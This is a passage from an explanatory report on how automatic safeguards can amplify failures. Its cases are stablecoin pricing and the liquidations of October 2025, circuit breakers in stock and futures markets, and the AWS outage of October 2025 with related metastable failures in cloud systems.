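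USDC returned to a dollar on Monday, so the fixed price turned out to be right and the reserves recovered. Even if Circle had lost all $3.3 billion, its other reserves would have covered about 92 cents per coin, more than the market price of 86 cents. But on Saturday nobody could be sure of a full recovery, and Circle had little capital of its own to cover a loss. Its equity was only $0.34 billion at the end of 2023, about a tenth of the money that had been at risk in March. MakerDAO's program had automatically exposed it to this risk, and the authorities' announcement rescued it.

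### October 2025: one coin with several prices

At 20:50 UTC on October 10, 2025, US President Donald Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Crypto prices plunged, and exchanges began liquidating perpetual futures, contracts without an end date that let traders bet on a token's price with mostly borrowed money. Galaxy's *Crypto's Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* puts the liquidations at more than $19 billion in about 24 hours. This is the usual figure and the largest on record. Ved's *The Great De-Leveraging* counts just over $5 billion, so the total depends heavily on the data source. Buyers also withdrew, and FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) reports that the amount of bitcoin on offer near the best prices shrank by more than 90% on important exchanges.

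Many traders on Binance used a coin called USDe as collateral. Its issuer, Ethena, holds crypto tokens and places an equal bet that they will fall, so gains on one side offset losses on the other. During the crash, USDe fell to about $0.65 on Binance, but Ved found that it cost about $0.94 on Bybit, another exchange, and $0.99 on Curve. Ethena kept redeeming the coins, and its reserves still exceeded their value.

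Binance valued collateral partly by the prices in its own order book, the list of offers to buy and sell on its exchange. LlamaRisk's *When Pricing Breaks* (2025) finds this in Binance's description of how it priced the tokens WBETH and BNSOL, and infers from price data that Binance treated USDe similarly. When USDe fell on Binance, the exchange marked down its customers' collateral and liquidated their positions. Selling their USDe lowered the price in the same order book, and Binance used that price to decide whom to liquidate next. Bybit also used Binance's price, so the error spread to an exchange where USDe had barely fallen.

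Binance knew about the weakness and had announced four days earlier that it would start valuing such tokens at the price at which their issuers would redeem them, but it had not finished the change.

Aave, a large lending program, held about $1 billion of USDe as collateral. It had fixed the value of USDe to that of Tether, so the fall in USDe's price on Binance did not cause it to liquidate borrowers. The movement of money after the crash suggests that Aave's valuation was right. In the next seven hours, people withdrew $1.24 billion of USDe from Binance and took about $894 million of it to Ethena, which redeemed it at full value.

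Rules other than a fixed price would also have worked. LlamaRisk notes that the price feed from Chainlink, an oracle service, never moved more than 0.65% from a dollar, and the feed from Pyth, another such service, moved at most 4.3%. A borrower with a reasonable margin would probably have avoided liquidation with either feed. The damage came from relying on a single market in which the engine was a large seller.

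### The dispute over Binance's role

Binance denies that it caused the crash. It says bad economic news hit a market with heavy borrowing and few buyers, according to cryptonewz's *Binance pins crypto's worst-ever liquidation day on macro risks, not exchange failure* (2026). Binance says its two technical problems came after most of the losses. Bloomberg Government's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) reports that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, called the accusations "far-fetched."

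Others disagree. The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* quotes the investor Haseeb Qureshi, who says Binance liquidated positions it should have left alone. DL News' *Binance campaign triggered October crypto collapse, says OKX CEO* reports that Star Xu, the head of the rival exchange OKX, blames a Binance marketing campaign for encouraging too much borrowing.

The timing supports Binance's account of how the crash began. According to Galaxy, which has a financial interest in Binance, bitcoin and Ether hit their lows between 21:20 and 21:42 UTC, when USDe was only beginning to slip. USDe hit its low in the next nine minutes. But prices elsewhere support the critics' account of what happened next. Binance has acknowledged that abnormal prices between 21:36 and 22:15 contributed to some liquidations, according to AMBCrypto. It initially paid affected users $283 million, according to The Block's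 *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses*, and offered around $600 million in total, according to Bloomberg Government. Binance's pricing rule probably did not cause the crash, but it added mistaken liquidations to it.

Binance has since added the redemption value to its price calculation for USDe, set a minimum price, and tightened its checks against prices on other exchanges. The minimum price would prevent a repeat of October 10, but it would also hide part of the loss if USDe lost its backing.

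### How strong the feedback was

During the crash, forced sales lowered prices and triggered more forced sales. Commentators usually describe the crash as a chain reaction, and White's *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown* calls it a "death spiral," but this mechanism may explain less of the crash than people assume.

*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) found a loop gain of only about 0.1 to 0.2 throughout the crash on Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every position and forced sale. At a gain of 0.2, $100 million of forced sales leads to another $25 million of forced sales in total. On this evidence, the crash was severe because the initial shock was large, many leveraged positions were exposed to it, and buyers disappeared.

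Hyperliquid's safeguards helped keep the gain low. When the exchange could not sell a position in the open market, a backstop took it over. The backstop absorbed 63% of the forced selling, which did not reach the order book or push the price down.

The measurement covers only one exchange, so it misses feedback between exchanges. A forced sale on Hyperliquid could lower prices on Binance and trigger liquidations there, and that selling could then affect Hyperliquid. The gain could therefore be 0.2 within each exchange but higher across all of them. Binance's loop through USDe might also have been much stronger, since its engine was selling the same asset it used to value the accounts.

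### Auto-deleveraging

Every futures contract has a trader on each side, so one trader's gain is another's loss. If the losing trader goes bankrupt and the exchange cannot close the position without a shortfall, an insurance fund covers the difference. Binance's fund paid out around $188 million on October 10, according to White. When such funds are not enough, the exchange forcibly closes profitable positions on the other side, a process called auto-deleveraging.

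Auto-deleveraging puts no sell order into the market, so it can interrupt the feedback loop between liquidations and prices. But it also creates a new risk for traders whose positions offset each other. Suppose a trader owns $1 million of Ether and has an equal bet that Ether will fall, so gains and losses nearly cancel out. If the exchange closes the bet, the trader would lose money if Ether fell, and may sell the Ether to avoid that risk.

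On Hyperliquid, auto-deleveraging closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. The designers of such rules had expected an exchange to use them once in an emergency, but *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) identifies about 16 rounds. The paper estimates that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $51.7 million more of the winning traders' profits than it needed to cover the shortfall. The best alternative tested on the same data would have taken about $3 million more than needed.

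Most exchanges rank winning traders by percentage profit multiplied by leverage (the size of a position relative to the trader's own money in it), then close positions from the top of the list. Campbell, Hey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* for ranking by leverage alone and reducing the most leveraged positions first.

Suppose two winning traders each have $100 of their own money at stake. Ann has a $1,000 position, so her leverage is 10, and Ben has a $500 position, so his is 5. The exchange has to close $600 of their positions. If Ben ranks first because his percentage profit is larger, the usual rule closes his whole position and $100 of Ann's, which leaves her leverage at 9. Campbell and colleagues would instead reduce Ann's position to $500, then cut both positions by $50. Both traders end up with leverage of 4.5, so each is less likely than before to go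 bankrupt if the price rebounds. They prove that this rule minimizes the exchange's risk when traders hold a single asset. With several assets, the exchange also has to consider which positions offset one another.

Campbell and colleagues also question whether auto-deleveraging always takes money from profitable traders. If the exchange closes a position at a fair price, the trader keeps the profit made so far and loses only the chance of more. They cite an analysis of October 10 which found that Hyperliquid closed traders' short positions near the low, just before prices rebounded, so the forced closing often worked in their favor. The estimate of $51.7 million therefore depends on treating the closed positions as confiscated profit.

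Chitra proves more broadly that no such rule can fully protect the exchange's solvency, its future revenue and fairness to traders at once. Hyperliquid stayed solvent, but the total value of open positions there was still down by almost half at the end of November, while Binance's had recovered. Some commentators blame Hyperliquid's aggressive auto-deleveraging, though traders could have left for other reasons.

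### November 2025: a real loss behind a stale price

Less than a month after Aave's fixed price had protected its users, the same kind of rule failed. In November 2025, Stream Finance's token xUSD suffered a real loss while some lending markets were still using an old price for it. *Bottlenecked* (2026) cites a retrospective by Euler, a lending program, that describes both the deteriorating collateral and the stale pricing. Euler reported no direct exposure in the markets its own organization managed. Calculating lenders' losses would also require records of debts and recoveries.

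Suppose a lending program values a token at $1 and lends up to 85 cents against it. A borrower deposits 1,000 tokens and borrows $850. If the tokens are really worth 30 cents each, the collateral is worth $300. The program still values it at $1,000, so it never starts a liquidation, and the lenders are short by $550.

Other people can then make the loss larger. Anyone can buy 1,000 of the tokens for $300, deposit them, borrow $850 and never repay. They gain $550 at the lenders' expense and can repeat this until the program has no money left to lend. MakerDAO's swap had the same weakness in 2023, when traders could exchange USDC for more than it was worth. Lenders who notice such borrowing have a reason to withdraw first, because those who wait are left with the unpaid loans.

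Using the market price would have reduced such losses but not always prevented them. If a token falls gradually, the engine can sell while the collateral still covers the debt. If it drops from $1 to 30 cents on a single announcement, even an engine with accurate prices sells too late. Using the market price would still stop people from borrowing 85 cents against a token worth 30 cents.

Some lending programs cannot correct a bad price source. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) examines markets where the creator chooses the price source, or oracle, at launch and voters can never replace it. Such an oracle can only become less suitable as trading moves elsewhere, so lenders need a larger safety margin from the start. MakerDAO could eventually make a repair, though its 48-hour timelock was too slow for a bank run.

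### Telling a faulty price from a real loss

USDe and xUSD could look the same to a program that sees only a falling price. To tell them apart, it needs evidence that does not come from the market. LlamaRisk, which sells price feeds, proposes valuing USDe at $1 as long as published records show enough reserves and Ethena is redeeming coins. If either condition fails, the feed switches to the market price. Applied to these episodes, the rule gives the following results:

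| Coin | Evidence apart from the market price | Value under the rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDC, March 2023 | Redemptions suspended; 8% of reserves out of reach | Market price | Returned to $1 |
| USDe, October 2025 | Redemptions open; reserves sufficient | $1 | Returned to $1 |
| xUSD, November 2025 | Real loss of backing | Market price, if the records revealed the loss | The loss was real |

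The rule would have overstated the risk to USDC, and some borrowers would have lost collateral because of a scare that lasted a weekend. But a cautious rule was reasonable, because the program had no way to determine whether the government would step in.

A lending program can reduce the harm from such mistakes by treating new and existing loans differently. It could stop lending against a coin as soon as the market price falls well below the fixed price, but liquidate existing borrowers only when reserves or redemptions also show a problem. With USDe, this would have paused new loans for about an hour. With xUSD, it would have stopped people from using the lending market to get rid of bad tokens, but it would not have recovered loans that were already unsafe.

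The evidence about reserves must also be reliable. An issuer that has lost money has a reason to hide the loss, and Terraform's founder lied about how UST had recovered in 2021. Successful redemptions are harder to fake, because the issuer has to pay out real money, but an insolvent issuer can keep paying until its reserves run out.

Galaxy objects to fixing a coin's value, arguing that if nobody will pay more than 65 cents for a coin, then 65 cents is its price. It also argues that a fixed value replaces the risk of a brief panic with the risk that the issuer fails. This is a fair criticism of Aave's rule, which would have kept USDe at the price of Tether even if Ethena had lost its reserves. The argument is less convincing as a defense of Binance's rule, because holders could sell USDe for far more on other exchanges at the same time.

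### Whether anything gave early warning

If cascades had warning signs, exchanges could tighten their rules before the forced selling began. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, tested for such signs in seven bitcoin crashes between May 2022 and October 2025. The Binance data covered about two months around each crash, with prices every minute and measures of borrowing and trading every five minutes.

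The test used the idea, from the study of tipping points, that a system close to tipping recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Each reading then resembles the one before it more closely (rising autocorrelation), and the readings vary more widely. Garcia Seuma removed the longer-term trend from each data series and checked whether either measure rose in the one to three days before the crash. Because the result can depend on the calculation's settings, each test used 39 combinations of them.

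October 2025 at first seemed to reveal a useful signal. Autocorrelation rose in the data on borrowing and trading, though not in the price. The same test on the crash of August 2024 gave almost the opposite result. The table shows how many of the 39 combinations found a significant rise:

| Data series | October 2025 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 4 | 28 |
| Total value of open futures positions | 23 | 3 |
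| Ratio of bets on a rise to bets on a fall, largest traders | 16 | 17 |
| The same ratio, all accounts | 21 | 4 |
| Ratio of buying to selling by traders who accept the current price | 29 | 1 |

The largest traders' ratio was the only series with some signal in both crashes, but it failed to signal the other two crashes of 2025. Price gave a signal before five of the seven crashes, but not before the two that followed sudden tariff news. Rising variance was not a useful warning because it appeared in most series before almost every crash but is also common in ordinary markets.

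The balance between buying and selling by traders who accept the current price became less variable before all six crashes with the necessary data. Garcia Seuma interprets this as a sign that trading had become persistently one-sided. A comparison with 300 ordinary moments suggests that the six results together are very unlikely to be due to chance, although two of them individually looked much like ordinary moments.

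That makes the pattern a poor warning signal. An alarm set at a level that only 5% of ordinary moments reach, and checked once a day, would have caught four of the six crashes and missed two. It would also go off on about 18 ordinary days a year, while the seven crashes occurred at a rate of about two a year.

In the later paper, Garcia Seuma also estimated the loop gain before each of the seven crashes and compared it with the typical value before similar price falls that did not turn into cascades. It was higher in only four cases, about what chance would produce. Exchanges therefore have to rely mainly on safeguards that work once a cascade has started, and people have little time to operate them. On Hyperliquid, 88% of the forced selling in October 2025 came within thirty minutes.

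## Studies of trading halts in stock and futures markets

Many stock and futures exchanges have circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading after a large price move. US exchanges have had them since 1988, and researchers have data on many thousands of pauses, whereas only a few stablecoins have collapsed on a large scale.

### Portfolio insurance and the first halts

US exchanges adopted circuit breakers after a crash in which some of the selling was automatic. That selling included portfolio insurance, a trading rule meant to keep an investor's holdings above a minimum value by selling as prices fell.

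Suppose a fund is worth $100 million and must not fall below $90 million, which leaves a cushion of $10 million. A simple version of the rule keeps five times the cushion, or $50 million, in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall by 10%, the fund loses $5 million and the cushion halves. The rule now allows only $25 million in shares, so the fund must sell $20 million of its remaining $45 million. If many funds do this and their sales lower prices by another 4%, the cushion shrinks to $4 million and the fund must sell another $4 million. A rule that can protect one small fund therefore amplifies a fall when many large funds follow it.

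The Dow Jones index of US shares fell 508 points, or 22.6%, on October 19, 1987, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020). Economists still disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed. Investors used it mainly in the United States, but share prices fell around the world, which suggests it was not the only cause. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel already had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and suffered some of the largest losses, which is evidence against expecting halts to prevent a crash.

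Supporters of the new US circuit breaker argued that a halt would give brokers time to contact clients and collect more collateral. The circuit breaker first stopped trading on October 27, 1997, when the Dow fell 554 points. That was more points than in 1987 but only 7.2% of the index, because the index had risen greatly since then. The exchanges had set the thresholds in points, so as the market rose, a smaller percentage fall was enough to trigger a halt. They later switched to percentages.

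### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indexes dropped by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, focuses on a mutual fund company that was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company's program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

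The program's designers treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but the program's own sales could raise the volume. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then buy those contracts and resell them to one another until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although no new buyers have appeared. The official report describes fast traders passing contracts back and forth in this way. According to FIA's *CFTC and SEC hold first meeting*, E-mini volume reached ten times its average level during the worst half hour, while offers to buy became scarce.

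*The Flash Crash*, which uses records that identify each trader's orders, finds that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the three previous days. Their trading could still have raised the volume that the selling program followed.

At 2:45 p.m. a safeguard at the futures exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, says the contract reopened at 1,056.75 and climbed to 1,097 within three minutes, a gain of almost 4%. The stock market had no such safeguard, and CME told regulators that share prices, which had moved with the futures until the pause, kept falling while the futures stopped.

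This comparison is suggestive, but CME Group had an interest in crediting its own safeguard, and the two markets were closely linked. Share prices might simply have taken longer to start recovering. A halt triggered by extreme prices also tends to occur near a low point, so prices would often recover somewhat even if the pause did nothing.

The selling program kept running until about 2:51 p.m., after prices had started to rise, so the recovery cannot have depended on the program stopping. Buyers came back either because the pause gave them time to act or because prices had become attractive, and one episode is not enough to tell which. FIA also reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but that far fewer orders were waiting near the market price than before.

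### Pauses in single stocks

US exchanges responded with a five-minute halt for any stock that moved 10% within five minutes. Moise (2023) reports that this rule halted large stocks too often, that erroneous trades triggered halts, and that the auctions to reopen trading worked poorly. In 2013 the exchanges began to replace this rule with price bands that move with a stock's recent average price.

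The new rule caused a different problem on August 24, 2015, when US exchanges paused individual stocks and funds more than 1,200 times. Many of these pauses involved exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

If a fund holds 100 stocks and 20 of them are not trading, nobody knows exactly what its holdings are worth, and a trader who buys the fund cannot sell those 20 stocks. Traders therefore offer much less for the fund or stop bidding. The prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings that morning, which triggered pauses in those funds too. Halting parts of a linked market disrupted the trading that kept prices in the other parts accurate.

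### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 1, 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, give the times at which the index reached each threshold:

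| Date | Down 5% | Trading resumed | Down 7%, market closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 4 | 1:12 p.m. | 1:27 p.m. | 1:33 p.m. |
| January 7 | 9:42 a.m. | 9:57 a.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

On January 7 the market was open for about 13 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker from the next day, after four trading days in which the stock market lost more than 10% of its value. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes a spokesman who denied that the mechanism was the main reason for the slump but said its negative effect "outweighed its positive effect."

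The thresholds were low for such a volatile market. BOFIT (2016), a Finnish central bank institute, reports that the rule would have suspended trading 20 times in the summer of 2015. The thresholds were also close together. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had a strong reason to sell immediately.

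But investors also had a reason to sell that week apart from the circuit breaker. In July 2015 the authorities had banned shareholders with more than 5% of a company from selling, and the ban was due to expire on January 8. According to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017), some analysts expected these shareholders to sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares.

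### The magnet effect

A rule that halts trading to interrupt a feedback loop of selling can add to the selling, because traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. Their sales make the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how an approaching trading halt can push prices down further. Investors who own shares during a halt cannot sell them if bad news arrives, so shares become riskier to hold as a halt approaches. Some investors sell, and the price has to fall far enough for others to accept the risk. That fall brings the price closer to the threshold that triggers the halt, which gives the remaining owners more reason to sell.

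The researchers compared the model's predictions with E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. The circuit breaker's effect is hard to isolate in these data, because a market that has fallen 6% is likely to be volatile whether or not trading would halt at 7%. Only in the model can researchers remove the circuit breaker and leave everything else unchanged.

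Jian and colleagues tested whether China's circuit breaker made abrupt price jumps more likely in index futures, comparing 2,700 minutes of trading before the rule with 624 minutes while it was in force. In the main contract, the share of minutes with a jump rose from 0.48% to 1.60%, and the average jump grew from 0.08% to 0.21%. The chance of a jump rose by about 1.2 percentage points for each percentage point the index moved closer to the 5% threshold. They found no such relationship in a comparison period without the rule, even though the index also made a large move then.

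Ordinary volatility did not rise significantly near the threshold. Neither did the chance that the price would fall in the next minute, which stayed around 50% even when the index was very close to a halt. The result for jumps rests on only ten jumps in the main contract and was not statistically significant in one of the other two contracts. Jian and colleagues also left out all trading after the first halt of each day, so their test excludes the rapid move from 5% to 7%, the part of the episode that most resembles a magnet effect.

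Evidence of a magnet effect in March 2020 is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that US share prices fell faster as they neared the threshold for a halt. But WFE, the stock exchanges' trade association, found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied nine halts in six countries that month and found that trading volume fell and markets became steadier in most of them. A magnet effect probably exists under some conditions, but these results do not support the idea that every circuit breaker causes a rush to sell.

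### The four US halts of March 2020

Under the rules in place by 2020, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stopped US share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stopped it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall stopped it for the rest of the day. The index reached the 7% threshold four times in ten days as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The times below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

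| Date | Halt began | Futures at their overnight limit beforehand | Index at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | Yes | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | Yes | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | Yes | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | No | −5.2% |

The index never reached the 13% threshold, but on three of the four days it closed lower than it had been when trading halted. The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members came from the exchanges that ran the circuit breaker, with advisers from large trading firms, so the group was partly judging its own rules.

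Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the magnet-effect model, interprets the same orderly trading differently. He saw no obvious signs of dysfunction and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts, Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* measures the effects of trading halts by comparing changes between groups. Prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. The halts also increased trading, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen furthest.

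### A stronger test from Tokyo

Exchanges pause trading when prices are already unstable, so a simple comparison of trading with and without pauses makes the pauses look harmful. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, avoided this problem by using the rules of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, which sets its thresholds for pauses in yen instead of percentages.

Suppose the threshold is 30 yen for all stocks priced between 1,000 and 1,500 yen. A stock at 1,000 yen has to move 3% to trigger a pause, but one at 1,450 yen has to move only 2.1%. If both were about to open 2.5% lower, trading would pause only in the second. This difference comes from the price each stock happened to be trading at, so researchers can use it to estimate the effect of the pause itself.

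They applied this method to the 500 most valuable companies on the exchange from 2014 to 2021, about 873,000 daily observations. Trading paused at the morning opening in roughly 9% of them. A pause reduced volatility over the next 30 minutes by about 31% on average and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. The reduction was only about 10% for the half hour starting 90 minutes after trading began. The simple comparison would have shown higher volatility after pauses.

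During the pauses, traders could still submit and cancel orders, and the exchange kept publishing the price at which orders would match. Order records show that many traders placed orders against the initial move at prices good enough to push the matching price back. By the time trading resumed, about 14% of the initial move had reversed.

On March 13, 2020, orders for Toyota shares pointed to an opening price of 5,850 yen, down from 6,309 the day before. The exchange delayed the opening for nine minutes and widened the permitted price range every three minutes. The stock opened at 5,926 yen. The price had recovered only a small part of its fall during the pause, which is reasonable if most of the bad news was real.

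Pauses helped less when the whole market was falling, or when a stock had recently lost value or been very volatile the day before, which is when people most want pauses to work. Kasahara and Yamada found no magnet effect, in which traders rush to get out before a pause, but they caution that this may not apply to pauses later in the day. Most of the pauses followed moves of only a few percent and took place before the day's trading had started, so traders had little opportunity to get out ahead of them.

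Studies of other markets are less favorable. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) found that pauses on Nasdaq helped prices reflect information but increased volatility and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. The study compared pauses with similar price moves from before the rule existed, so other changes in the market could have affected the result. Its sample was also mainly smaller, less traded stocks after larger moves. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) examined 10,000 financial instruments in the European Union and found lower volatility after halts but a wider gap. The disagreement about volatility may reflect the research methods, the design of the pauses, or both.

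### Which design features seem to matter

Thresholds need to suit the market's normal volatility and be far enough apart. China's first threshold, 5%, was within the range of an ordinary bad day, and its second was only two points higher. The first two US thresholds are six points apart. A wider gap gives the market more room to settle after reopening, but the two countries differed in too many other ways for this comparison to prove that the gap was decisive.

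Changing what triggers a halt might also help. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a mathematical model that halting trading at a set level of volatility, instead of a set price, weakens the magnet effect. Chen similarly recommends looking for direct evidence that trading has become disorderly.

The evidence on how long halts should last is weaker. Five seconds may have been enough for the E-mini in 2010, when the problem was a brief shortage of buy orders, but China's 15-minute halt did not prevent a second one. In Tokyo the median pause lasted three minutes, and a pause could end as soon as enough opposing orders arrived. The clearest warning is about closures for the rest of the day. *An experimental study of circuit breakers* found in nine laboratory markets that the prospect of a closure made participants trade earlier. The circuit breakers moved prices neither closer to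 the asset's true value nor further from it.

Linked markets also need compatible rules. Before three of the halts in March 2020, S&P 500 futures had fallen to their 5% overnight limit, so traders could not use them to judge how much further shares were likely to fall. CME Group has since widened that limit to 7% to match the threshold for halting share trading. After a halt, it now reopens futures five minutes before the stock market reopens to give share traders a reference price.

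A pause also depends on people using it to bring in buy orders. Tokyo's traders did so, but halting Terra's blockchain in May 2022 did not rescue LUNA, which had already lost almost all its value. Even firms that have agreed with an exchange to keep offering to buy and sell may not help. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (2026) finds that when a sudden slide hit several stocks at once, these firms switched from buying to selling as it unfolded. They probably feared that other sellers knew something they did not. Prices fell further than the news justified, and none of these slides triggered the exchange's automatic pause.

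## Incident reports from cloud services and power grids

Some investors sell because they expect others to sell. Server and power plant failures don't involve this kind of panic, so they can help show whether automatic protection amplifies a fault even without it.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and software to other companies. Late on October 19, 2025, its DynamoDB database in Northern Virginia became unreachable, starting a disruption that lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

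AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the first failure to the automation that kept the database's address up to date. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. One AWS program regularly wrote plans listing the servers that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put these plans into effect independently, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. That night, two of the copies interfered with each other:

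1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Enactor B put a much newer plan into effect and began deleting old ones.
3. Enactor A, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. Enactor B's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the one in use.

The deletion emptied DynamoDB's DNS record and left every Enactor unable to apply another plan. Staff identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the record by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, about two and a half hours after the failure.

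Keeping spare copies and deleting old plans are both sensible precautions. As with Terra's oracle, a reading that was correct when taken had become wrong by the time a program acted on it, because of a delay. This first fault did not make itself worse, but two later ones did.

The first of these affected EC2, the AWS service that runs customers' virtual servers on physical machines. A management program holds a lease on each machine, a time-limited record that the two are in contact, and EC2 starts new virtual servers only on machines with a current lease. Leases expired while the DynamoDB database was down. When the database came back, the program tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The program made no progress even though the database was working again. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming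 work and began restarting selected management machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were restored by 5:28 a.m.

### Health checks that removed working servers

The other self-feeding fault began in the load balancers, which spread requests across many servers. An automatic health check tests each server and removes any that fail. That morning, AWS was putting new servers into service before their network settings had fully arrived, so working servers failed some checks and passed others. The system kept removing and restoring them.

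These changes overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered automatic failover, which stops sending traffic to an entire zone (a group of data centers). Suppose an application runs in three zones, each able to handle 40% of its normal traffic. If failover removes one working zone, the other two can handle only 80%, so a fifth of requests cannot be served. Failover then causes the shortage it was meant to prevent, even though no customer has lost confidence in AWS.

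AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 engineers switched off automatic failover, which returned the working servers to service and, according to AWS, ended the connection errors. They switched it back on at 2:09 p.m., once EC2 had recovered. Until then, the load balancers could not have failed over automatically if a zone had really failed, but AWS mentions no such failure.

Nobody can tell from AWS's account how long the errors would have lasted if failover had stayed on. The network delays behind the false alarms ended at 10:36, an hour after engineers switched off failover. The health checks might then have recovered by themselves, or the overload might have continued, as it had with the leases. AWS promises in *Post-Event Summaries* to publish an account after major outages, but it writes these accounts itself. This one omits the number of working servers that failover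 removed, so outsiders cannot estimate the loop gain.

Other automatic repairs made things worse because they depended on replacements that were not available. Redshift, a data-analysis service, tried to replace machines whose login credentials had expired. EC2 could not start the replacements, so some customers' systems remained unusable until the next day. A liquidation engine has a similar problem when it tries to sell collateral and there are no buyers.

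AWS plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. Slowing the removals would have helped more here than slowing a death spiral does, because the servers worked and were only waiting for their network settings. In a real failure, however, the limit would keep some broken servers in use for longer.

### Metastable failures

The lease problems continued for three hours after the database recovered. Engineers call this a metastable failure, in which a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state that sustains itself. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) credits Bronson and colleagues with introducing the idea and Huang and colleagues with collecting more cases from industry.

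*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarizes a study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. Retries, in which a program repeats an unanswered request, helped sustain more than half of them. The study also classed at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade as metastable. The paper lists the DNS fault of October 2025 as another example, but the lease failure fits the definition better. The DNS record stayed empty because the automation could not repair it, not because of overload.

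Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulate a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. If a request goes unanswered, the client repeats it every four steps, so on average a quarter of the waiting requests produce a retry at each step. After a surge has ended and new requests are back to 30, the arithmetic is roughly as follows:

| Requests waiting | Retries per step | Total arriving per step | Backlog |
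|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 32 | Shrinks |
| 20 | 5 | 35 | Stays the same |
| 40 | 10 | 40 | Grows |
| 100 | 25 | 55 | Grows faster |

The server recovers from a short surge that leaves 8 requests waiting, but one that leaves 40 waiting can disable it indefinitely. Whether the disturbance dies away or grows depends on its size, which a single figure for the loop gain would not show. The table understates the problem because the server also wastes capacity on retries of requests it has already answered.

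Operators usually respond by shedding load, or turning some requests away. With 40 requests waiting, they would have to cut new requests below 25 per step to shrink the backlog, even though the server handled 30 easily before the surge. Farahbakhsh and colleagues instead recommend changing the order of work, either by making clients wait longer after each failed attempt or by having the server answer new requests before retries. In their model, either change lets the system recover.

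Testing each part separately can also miss the danger. In one reported incident, an air-conditioning failure caused a computer to overheat, so a temperature controller put it to sleep. A program that distributed work treated the sleeping computer as idle and gave it more to do, which kept it overheating. Each program was designed to stabilize something, but neither took account of the other.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a metastable failure requires a cycle of parts that can destabilize one another. Such a cycle does not always cause a failure, because timing also matters. In a gaming company's server pool, for example, the trouble arose because shutdown commands took effect faster than commands to start replacement servers.

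### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the official investigation. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, led by two people from unaffected operators. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and its final report in March 2026.

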